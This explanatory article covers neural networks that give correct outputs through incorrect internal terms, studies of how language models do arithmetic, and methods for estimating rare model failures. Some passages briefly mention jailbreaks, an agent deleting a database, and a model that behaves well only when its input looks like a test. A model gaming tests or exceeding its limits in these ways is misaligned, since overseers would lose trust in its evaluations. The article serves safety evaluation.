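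Rotating the vector of 1,000 hidden values in a quadratic network before squaring them changes nearly all of the network's half a million weights, but not the sum of the squares. The original and rotated networks therefore have the same coefficients and the same logit at every point in the input space. It would be odd to say that one is right for better reasons than the other. The coefficients describe what a network computes across the whole input space, but not how its hidden units compute it.

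*What do AI algorithms actually learn?* defines wrong rules in a similar way. In it, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) propose that networks learn "false structures", which are simpler than the true rule and agree with it on the training data. In their thought experiment, every training picture of a fire engine also contains a small blue line, so a learner may think the foreign word for "fire engine" means "blue line". Their formal definition requires a false structure to disagree with the true rule on at least one input, so a model that is right on every input cannot have one. They suggest measuring a false structure's harm by the probability of the inputs on which it disagrees with the true rule. By that measure, the network trained on a million points has a false structure that does almost no harm.

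Whether the network misunderstands its task depends largely on which inputs the task includes. The network with coefficients scattered from 0.6 to 0.99 agrees with the true rule on every point of both spheres. Between the spheres, its answer depends on direction as well as length. It classifies a point of length 1.1 as "outer" on an axis with a coefficient of 0.99 and as "inner" on an axis with a coefficient of 0.6. This network has no false structure if the task includes only the two spheres, but it does have one if the task also includes the points between them and the right answer is the nearer sphere.

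Two methods can give the same answer to every question and still work differently. Addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after division by 113, has 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A table that stores all the answers is always right, and so is a procedure that adds and takes the remainder. The table has no understanding under Freeborn's definition, because it is only memorisation. Freeborn trained a network on 60% of the pairs and found that it eventually answered the others almost perfectly, with internal scores organised around the sum of the two numbers. Freeborn describes this network as "correct for the right kind of reason".

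The difference between the table and the procedure matters when someone wants to do something new, such as change 113 to another number. It also affects what one can learn from a model. Oh and Jin argue that scientists cannot discover how a phenomenon works just by explaining the inner workings of a network that predicts it, even if the predictions are perfect and the explanation is perfectly accurate. Suppose two models both predict perfectly, but only one works as the phenomenon does. A scientist with that model would reach a true conclusion, but a scientist with the other would have equally good evidence for a false one. Telling the models apart requires outside evidence, such as an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Oh and Jin accept that someone who only wants predictions doesn't need any of this.

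A point's label in the spheres task depends on its length by definition, so there is no hidden mechanism for a network to match. If two networks agree at every point in space, saying that one is right for the "wrong reasons" can only mean that it would be harder to modify, explain or reuse. That may be a good reason to prefer the other network, but it doesn't mean that the first misunderstands which sphere a point is on.

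### Three questions in one word

A search can show that a network is not correct everywhere by finding one misclassified point, but showing that it is correct everywhere requires a proof.

Whether a network stays correct under distribution shift, a change in the source of its inputs, depends on the change. The million-point network's error rate would stay negligible if 90% of the points came from one sphere, but the network could fail often on points that have most of their length on a few badly weighted axes. Testing this requires inputs from the new source or inputs altered in the relevant way.

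A network can compute the right internal variable and still give wrong answers. A quadratic network whose coefficients are all 1.1 weights every direction equally, so its total is exactly proportional to squared length. But it misclassifies every point on the inner sphere because its threshold is in the wrong place. Its test error is therefore worse than that of the network trained on a million points, even though the trained network doesn't measure length correctly. Detecting this difference requires reading the weights or measuring separately how the logit responds to length and to direction.

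## Right answers from partial or tangled rules in larger networks

Researchers have found other models that reach right answers by adding up parts that seem inadequate on their own. These models resemble the quadratic network to varying degrees, but nobody can count the wrong numbers in a language model or an image classifier as one can in that network.

### Weak features that add up to a strong one

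*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest related example, an artificial task in which a model must predict a label y from d + 1 numbers, or features. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is a small number on the order of 1/√d.

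Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, so on a typical input nearly half of them point to the wrong label. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. That is a small change for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but it moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average is then right only 0.13% of the time.

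Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier for this task with an ordinary error rate of δ gets at most p/(1 − p) · δ of the attacked inputs right, which is 19δ when p is 0.95. At that value of p, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is right on at most 19% of attacked inputs.

The bound holds because attacked inputs look like ordinary inputs from the other class. Suppose the label is +1 and an attacker makes the weak features look like those of a −1 input. The first feature still indicates +1 95% of the time. The same combination occurs without an attack when the label is −1 and the first feature is misleading, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier can't tell these inputs apart, so it must misclassify the ordinary ones to classify the attacked ones correctly.

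As in the spheres task, terms that are almost uninformative individually give a reliable total, and a small coordinated change reverses the answer. But none of the weights here is wrong, because counting the weak features equally is close to the best possible rule for ordinary inputs. More data would not change that, although it gave the quadratic network perfect coefficients. A classifier can resist this attack only by giving up some accuracy. One that uses the first feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

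Real data can show a similar trade-off. In linear classifiers for handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that standard training gave weight even to weakly informative pixels. Leaving those pixels out made the classifier more robust but less accurate.

### How Llama3-8B subtracts

Arithmetic is a useful test for larger networks because its correct rules are known exactly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models calculate by a general method or recall answers from their training text. They mostly studied Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

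The prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with operands up to 300. The models read and write text in units called tokens, and the researchers used only prompts whose answer was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step, without written working.

These models contain attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position. To find which components mattered, the researchers ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with its output for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the correct answer, 158, became less likely or the other prompt's answer, 38, became more likely, the component contributed to the calculation. The components that matter for a task form what researchers call a circuit.

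In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. This circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance when everything outside it was replaced with average values.

Each MLP layer's output is a sum over its neurons:

output = Σ hₙvₙ

Here hₙ is the activation of neuron n, which depends on the prompt, and vₙ is a fixed list of numbers. Adding vₙ to the model's internal state can raise the scores of some possible answers and lower those of others. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for correct arithmetic.

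The researchers compared the behaviour of these neurons with a list of simple rules, such as whether a number falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder after division or contains a certain digit. They classed a neuron as a heuristic neuron if the prompts on which it had the strongest effect overlapped by more than 60% with those that fit a rule. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% were heuristic neurons.

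The threshold is fairly lenient, and people wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories may reflect how humans think more than how the model works.

### How partial rules single out 158

For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180. It favours the numbers in that range, 30 of which are wrong. The prompt also matches a rule for even first operands. Neurons that respond to only one operand often provide information for later layers rather than favouring particular answers.

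Three made-up rules of the kinds on the researchers' list show how such neurons can jointly pick one answer. Suppose some neurons favour numbers whose tens digit is 5, others favour numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and others favour numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. From 0 to 999, these rules fit 100, 200 and 250 numbers, respectively. Between 150 and 180, only 158 fits all three.

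| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Tens digit is 5 | Remainder 3 (÷ 5) | Remainder 2 (÷ 4) | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| 153 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| 154 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| 178 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 258 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |

If the neurons for each rule together add 5 to the score of every number that fits the rule, 158 scores 20 and the next-highest numbers score 15. The model converts scores to probabilities exponentially, so 158 is about 150 times as likely as any one of those numbers.

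Nikankin and colleagues switched off heuristic neurons to test whether they cause the answers. Switching off all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. Many answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them, and because some neurons do not respond to every prompt that fits their rule.

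In a more targeted test, the researchers used the operands and the correct answer to work out which rules should apply to a prompt, then switched off the neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

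They also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, to find the cause of the errors. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of applicable rules did not explain the errors. But those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score. The difference was small and the sample was only 100 prompts, so other causes may also be important.

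### Partial rules and false terms

The rule "the answer lies between 150 and 180" is true but incomplete when the answer is 158, and other rules supply the missing information. An incorrect coefficient, by contrast, gives the length along its axis too much or too little weight, and the total is right only because other coefficients are off in the opposite direction.

Repairing only some of the parts would show the difference. Making a heuristic neuron respond to every prompt that fits its rule should only strengthen the correct answer. In the invented spheres network, however, half of the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4, and the high ones compensate for the low ones. Lowering only the high ones to 0.8, a correct value, would make the network misclassify about a quarter of the outer sphere.

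Some cancellation may occur in language models too. Neurons follow their rules imperfectly, so a neuron may favour a wrong answer that other neurons have to outweigh. Nikankin and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Llama3-8B's errors are also easier to find than the spheres network's. The model got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, but only 84% of multiplications. A few dozen random problems would reveal such error rates, whereas testing any feasible number of random points would not reveal the spheres network's errors.

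These results don't show how accurately current frontier models calculate. All four models are small or old by 2026 standards, and the experiment did not let them write out intermediate steps. Accuracy also depends heavily on the problems and the prompt. GPT-J got 23% of the additions right in this study but 80.5% in a later one, which used smaller numbers and added instructions to the prompt.

### Evidence for a more unified method

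In that later study, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models have a more coherent method than a collection of separate rules. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number *a* roughly as a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

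Each sine and cosine pair gives a position on a dial with T steps. To add 36 and 59, a model could start at 36 on every dial and turn each one forward by 59 steps, a method researchers call the Clock algorithm. The ten-step dial would end at 5 and the hundred-step dial at 95. The hundred-step dial alone would be enough if it were perfectly accurate, but its neighbouring positions are only 3.6° apart. On the ten-step dial they are 36° apart, so it gives the last digit much more reliably.

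Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the idea by replacing parts of a model's internal state with values calculated from the nine-part formula. At some layers of GPT-J, the formula for the sum preserved the answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. Removing the dials and the linear part from an operand's representation did about as much damage as removing the whole representation. Layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J mostly build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

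This account and that of Nikankin and colleagues may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that favours answers with a remainder of 3 after division by 5 could be responding to one position on a five-step dial. If so, the rules are partial views of a shared representation, and their agreement is less of a coincidence than it would be if they were separate heuristics.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which a model combines the dial positions for two numbers into the positions for their sum. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B than for the other models. They accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods working together.

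Other work has not identified a single method that language models use for arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for different digits of the answer and calls a unified understanding of how language models do basic arithmetic an open problem. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic number representations in all the language models it examined, but finds that similar-looking representations can function differently in different models.

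Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied a newer model, Gemma4-12B, in *Beyond the Readout*. They compared additions and subtractions with the same answer, such as 17 + 35 and 91 − 39, presented as text or as an image. For each format and operation, they found 22 directions in the model's internal state that largely control its answer. Swapping the values along these directions between two prompts made the model give the other prompt's answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

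Directions learned from text worked poorly on images, and vice versa. For the same operation, directions learned from one format had on average only 53% of the effect of directions learned from the format being tested. After a rotation and a uniform rescaling, this rose to 91%. The model therefore arranges numbers in nearly the same pattern in both formats, but along different axes.

The shared pattern does more than prepare the current digit. Gemma4-12B writes its answers one digit at a time, and 13 of the directions hardly affect the current digit. When two answers had the same first digit, swapping their values along those 13 directions left that digit unchanged but switched the next one in 78% of cases. The model had already computed the full number and stored the part it had not yet written.

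This is good evidence of a unified representation of numbers, but it doesn't show how the model calculates them. The measurements come from layer 43 of 48, just before the model begins its answer. The dials also explain less here than in the earlier models. The 11 most periodic directions accounted for 23% of the effect in Gemma4-12B, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

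A network can be tangled inside even if all its outputs are right. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input.

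One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing among variations. Kumar and colleagues gave a network with an equivalent structure random weights and trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull, and the copy looks identical.

Displaying every hidden neuron as an image, with colours showing its activation at each pixel, reveals how each network builds its picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists from layer to layer, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The neurons of the trained copy form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output.

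They also varied individual weights. In the bred network, changing one weight can open the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained copy, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways with no clear meaning. They found the same contrast for pictures of a butterfly and an apple.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts do work that one shared part could do, such as drawing the two sides of the face. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They call the ideal alternative a unified factored representation.

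A network can look disorganised because its order is visible only along different axes. In a perfect quadratic network, for example, each hidden unit can mix all 500 coordinates, and the simple structure appears only after a rotation. Kumar and colleagues tested whether this explained the copy's apparent disorder by looking at its activations along other axes and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorganised, while the bred network continued to change in meaningful ways.

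The copied skull has no noticeable error at any pixel, unlike the spheres network, where a wrong coefficient gives a wrong answer at some point on a sphere. The skull's disorder matters only if someone changes the weights, for instance by training the network further.

The comparison also favours the bred network. Lehman and Stanley (2026) write in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* that Picbreeder rewards networks whose small changes produce variations that people find interesting. Conventional training rewarded the copy only for matching one picture. The experiment shows that networks with identical outputs can have very different structures, but it covered only three pictures, so it cannot establish how common disorder is in networks that learn from varied data.

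Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it limits their creativity and ability to learn, especially on subjects with little training data. Their evidence is mostly indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong in all three trials with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether its counting had become unified or whether it had just learned to cover more cases separately.

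The paper also cites heuristic neurons as evidence of fracturing, in which different neurons do the same job in different contexts. But heuristic neurons do different jobs within one calculation. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests for fracturing by presenting arithmetic as symbols, word problems and computer code. It identifies the neurons that matter most in each format, then checks how many are common to all three. A large overlap would count against severe fracturing in basic arithmetic, while a small one would support it.

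### Does the hidden structure matter?

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, accepts the fracturing hypothesis and offers a theoretical explanation, but reports no experiments. Training on observations rewards correct predictions, but many internal structures can make the same predictions yet respond differently when someone intervenes on their parts. Training therefore does little to favor the structure that matches how the world works.

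Two experimental follow-ups involve Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who also co-wrote the original paper. In their own study, they tested whether a tidy network forgets less during further training. Their simplest example is the function |x|, which a person can build from two ReLU units as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). They compared this hand-built network with one that learned the same function by gradient descent.

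They then trained both networks on positive inputs only, repeatedly changing the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps. After 20 cycles, they tested both networks on negative inputs. The hand-built network had kept the original function much better than the other one.

This advantage depended on the new task. The hand-built network also forgot when the slope changed in one large jump. It forgot more than the trained network when the new target was a sawtooth wave, which does not share the symmetry of |x|.

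The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained copies when only part of the picture changed. Most of the new target pictures came from varying a weight in the Picbreeder network, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check this, Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model create a skull with a smaller nose and another with an open mouth. The Picbreeder network still forgot less, though not every edited target worked equally well.

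In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce tidier networks by gradient descent. They trained a small second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's activations. They then penalised the main network when the reconstruction was poor, which pushed it towards simple, regular patterns. On the butterfly picture, this produced neurons that followed the picture's symmetry more closely.

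They also applied the method to division modulo 97. With the penalty, a small language model needed a median of about 12 times fewer training steps to answer at least 99% of unseen problems correctly. This count excludes the work of training the second network.

The comparison model, which had only a standard penalty on large weights, also succeeded eventually. In one run, it fitted its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve the unseen problems. By then, its neurons had developed highly regular patterns too, so conventional training can produce an organised network.

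## Estimating errors too rare to sample

Testing on random inputs puts an upper limit on a model's error rate, but doubling the number of tests only halves the limit. A model that errs on a share q of inputs passes N independent random tests with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. This probability drops below 5% once q exceeds about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a model passes N tests without an error, its error rate is therefore below 3/N with 95% confidence.

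For the 20 million points that Gilmer and colleagues used, the limit is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A network with an error rate of 10⁻⁸ would pass the same test 82% of the time.

The invented network, with 250 coefficients of 1.2 and 250 of 0.4, has an inner-sphere error rate of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finding one error by random sampling would take, on average, about 8 × 10¹⁶ inner-sphere points, and measuring the rate to within 10% would take about a hundred times as many.

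Three other approaches need far less work: calculating the rate from the weights, sampling from a distribution in which errors are common and correcting for the difference, or breaking the rare event into a chain of more common ones.

### Three methods on the invented network

The normal approximation is a calculation from the weights, but it can be far too high or too low. A related calculation gives a guaranteed limit. The network errs on the inner sphere when X = Σ(αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is above 0, and then eᵗˣ is above 1 for any positive t. Since eᵗˣ is never negative, the chance of an error cannot exceed the average of eᵗˣ, which gives

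error rate ≤ ∏ 1/√(1 − 2t(αᵢ − 1))

for any positive t that keeps every number under the square roots positive. With t = 5/6, the limit is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶, about 20 times the true rate. Gilmer and colleagues found standard bounds of this type, called Chernoff bounds, too loose for their networks. This one is fairly tight because t suits the coefficients.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, that produces errors more often. Each error then counts only in proportion to how likely it was under the original distribution:

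error rate ≈ (1/N) Σ p(xⱼ)/g(xⱼ) · 1[xⱼ is an error]

Here p is the probability (or density) of an input under the original distribution, g is its probability (or density) under the proposal, and the last factor is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

For the invented network, one can draw 500 normal numbers, multiply the 250 on the heavily weighted axes by √3, and rescale the result to length 1. Half of these points are errors. Each error is given a weight of at most 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the estimate, to correct for how much less likely uniform sampling is to produce it. About 900 points are enough to estimate the error rate to within 10%. Choosing a good proposal requires some idea of where the errors are, though. If one stretched the other 250 coordinates instead, practically none of the points would be errors and the estimate would be zero.

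Splitting needs only a score that rises as an input gets closer to an error. The network's own total, Σαᵢzᵢ², works well:

1. Draw many random points on the inner sphere and compute their totals.
2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the points exceed, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving points to restore the original number. Move each copy in small random steps along the sphere, rejecting any step that takes its total below the threshold.
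4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the next threshold would be above 1, where errors begin. Then count the share of points with a total above 1.

The estimate is the product of all the shares. For the invented network, the calculation would take sixteen rounds with a share of one tenth each, and a final share of about 12%.

Engineers have used this method for over two decades to estimate how often structures fail. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many samples it needs, which is the number of points per round times the number of factors of ten in the probability. With 20,000 points per round, an event with probability 10⁻⁵ takes about 100,000 samples, whereas ordinary sampling takes 10 million. By the same rule, the invented network would take about 340,000.

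Many failures have no obvious score. Wang and colleagues construct one by comparing a network's internal representation of an input with those of known failures and known normal inputs. They tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, in a simulated population of mostly harmless users. When at least one user in a thousand was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. The method needs examples of failures, which may not exist for a model that has passed every test. They also prove a limit on how far the estimate can overshoot, under an assumption about each round's estimate, but they have no matching limit on underestimates, which are usually more dangerous.

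### Rare tokens in small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) calls the general problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when that probability is too low to estimate by sampling.

They tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions of random text, such as hexadecimal strings, English words and pieces of Python code, with each token drawn independently. Each method estimated the probability that a particular token would get the highest score as the next token. For reference, they measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. For each model and distribution, they selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities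 between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to about 65,000 samples, in which ordinary sampling would produce fewer than one example of each token on average.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples input tokens more often if they tend to raise the target token's score, treating each position in the text separately. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs and favours those that give the target a high score, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

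The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, work without finding any input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the gap would close. The more elaborate one splits the model's last internal vector for each sample into two parts, one along a single important direction and the other the remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial vectors, and counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

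The researchers scored each estimate p̂ of a true probability p with the loss p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average losses.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
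| Extrapolation, recombined vectors | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling outperformed the other methods, and the random walk did best on the largest model. The estimates were still rough. For the four-layer model, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for a constant guess. The researchers had also adjusted each method's raw output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

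Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because finding an input that produces a rare output can be much harder than estimating how likely that output is. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the bits as random immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output's probability.

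### Scoring estimates of zero

Importance sampling often finds no example of the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero, which makes Wu and Hilton's loss infinite. Their fitted adjustment avoids this by replacing zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂

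The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is about 1.5, the loss is the same for an estimate ten times too low as for one ten times too high, and larger values penalise underestimates more. Setting α = 2 and ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss. For any α, the loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting their honest estimate.

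Another splitting method works on the model's internal vectors, so it avoids searching through text. It tracks the difference between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, and the event begins when this difference reaches zero. Between rounds, the method moves the vectors in random steps that tend towards values typical of a probability distribution fitted to vectors from real inputs.

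The ranking of the methods depended on α. With α = 1.5, the splitting method had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the recombination method did better than splitting because recombination tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer.

Some of the sampled vectors may not correspond to any possible text. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples. Parulekar and Liu say their estimates are diagnostic evidence and do not certify safety.

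### Rare events in a model's own output

Language models usually choose each token at random according to a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different outputs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often these choices lead to a specified event. They are concerned about AI agents, which run code and use other software with little supervision and might, for example, delete an important database.

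Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights. They train the copy to make the event more likely, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. The event is too rare to guide this training, so they use a stand-in that changes gradually. If the event is that a certain word appears, the stand-in is the average log-probability of that word at each step.

The paper gives a formula for the variance of the resulting estimate, relative to the square of the true probability:

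(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the copy's outputs that show the event. D measures how unevenly the copy raises the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen, and is zero if it makes them all more likely by the same factor. For the stretched points on the invented network, r is one half and D is about 4, so the relative variance is about 9/N.

A large D can be hard to notice. If the copy learns one route to the event and neglects the others, the neglected routes rarely appear in its samples, so the estimates can agree closely with one another and still be far too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the samples cannot prove that the copy covers every route.

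The tests covered 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small, about 1,100 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. Even including the time to train the copy, the method used roughly 950 times less computing time. For one event with a probability of 0.26%, however, it used about 60 times more computing time than ordinary sampling, because training takes a fixed amount of time.

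The researchers could check these estimates because the model assigns a probability to every possible token at each step, so even an output without the target token helps show how likely that token was. Real agent failures can't be checked this way, and the experiments did not include any. The events they tested were the appearance of one or more chosen tokens and text that a simple classifier rated as profane.

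### Calculating a network's average output from its weights

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, extends weight-based calculation to networks with several layers. Like Wu and Hilton's paper, it comes from the Alignment Research Center, but the first authors are different people named Wu. The networks are fully connected, with random weights and normally distributed inputs, and the goal is to estimate the average output of a particular network without running it on any input.

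The method tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones describe departures from a bell curve. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and calculates approximate cumulants after each layer, up to the output. The normal approximation for the quadratic network uses the same idea but only tracks first- and second-order cumulants.

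For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the researchers prove that this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

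They also estimated how often a value inside a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold. Their estimates took about as much computation as 5,700 samples and had a typical error below 30% for probabilities around 2 × 10⁻⁶. With that much computation, sampling is less accurate than guessing that the probability is zero.

The guarantees apply only to random weights, and the researchers expect that extending them to trained networks will require information about how training shaped those networks. They conjecture, but have not proved, that with this information calculation can always match or beat sampling. If they are right, it would be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

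### A low error rate does not show that the terms are right

Even a perfect estimate of the error rate would not show whether a network adds up the right terms. The quadratic network trained on a million points has a negligible error rate on random points, although most of its coefficients are incorrect.

Importance sampling and splitting work by finding errors, so they can provide examples, which are more useful than an estimate alone. An estimate of zero from these methods proves little, because the search may have missed errors that exist. Extrapolation and calculation from the weights give an estimate but no examples.

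Even a very small error rate matters when people use a model often enough. After 20 million tests without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 150 per billion uses. Yang and colleagues point out that if more than a billion people run AI agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. A good estimate of the error rate could also guide training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to training it on the failures that the search finds, but other methods might reduce failures that nobody has found.

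A low error rate also gives some protection if the source of the inputs changes. If no input becomes more than M times as likely as before, the error rate can rise at most M-fold. In high dimensions, however, M can be enormous even for a modest change. Suppose the invented network's 250 heavily weighted input coordinates are made 20% larger before the points are rescaled to length 1. M is then about 6 × 10¹⁹, so the guarantee is useless. The actual error rate rises about 400 million-fold, to 5 × 10⁻⁹.

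Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that the model could meet in use. This could even expose a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test. But each input would have a tiny probability. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens are possible. To rule out failure on even one of these texts, an estimate would have to be reliable below 10⁻⁴⁷, but the language-model experiments checked estimates only down to about 10⁻⁹.

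## Changing the inputs so that wrong terms stop cancelling

Incorrect coefficients cancel on the spheres because a random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over any large group of axes. A test to expose them needs inputs whose squared length is spread differently. The correct answers for those inputs must also be known, or nobody can tell whether a surprising output is a mistake.

### Stretching points along the heavily weighted axes

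The invented network, with 250 coefficients of 1.2 and 250 of 0.4, shows how much the spread matters. It misclassifies an inner-sphere point when more than three quarters of the point's squared length lies on the axes with a coefficient of 1.2. The stretched points from the importance-sampling example make a suitable test. They are normally distributed numbers with three times the variance on those axes, rescaled to length 1, so they all lie on the inner sphere and the correct answer is certain.

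Let A be the sum of the 250 squares on the heavily weighted axes before stretching, and B the sum of the other 250. After stretching, the heavily weighted axes' share of the total is 3A/(3A + B), which exceeds three quarters exactly when A exceeds B. A and B have the same distribution, so this happens half the time. The error rate rises from about 10⁻¹⁷ to 50%, while a network whose coefficients are all 0.8 still makes no mistakes.

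| Variance on the heavily weighted axes, relative to the others | Error rate on the inner sphere |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary points) | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 1.44 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 0.07% |
| 2.5 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 99% |

At a ratio of 2, a tester would find an error about once in 1,400 points.

Stretching the inputs along the heavily weighted axes hides errors on the outer sphere, because it pushes the total further above the threshold. Those errors appear when the lightly weighted axes have three times the variance instead. The network then misclassifies about a third of outer-sphere points and almost none on the inner sphere.

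### The tester has to find the axes

Someone who invents a network knows its axes, but the axes of a trained quadratic network are rotated relative to the input coordinates. If the variance were tripled on 250 axes chosen at random, about 125 of them would be heavily weighted, so their share would stay near one half and the network would still pass.

Even a point with its whole length on one input coordinate may be a weak test. If the network's axes are randomly oriented, the point's length is spread over them as a random point's would be, so the network would probably classify all 500 such points correctly.

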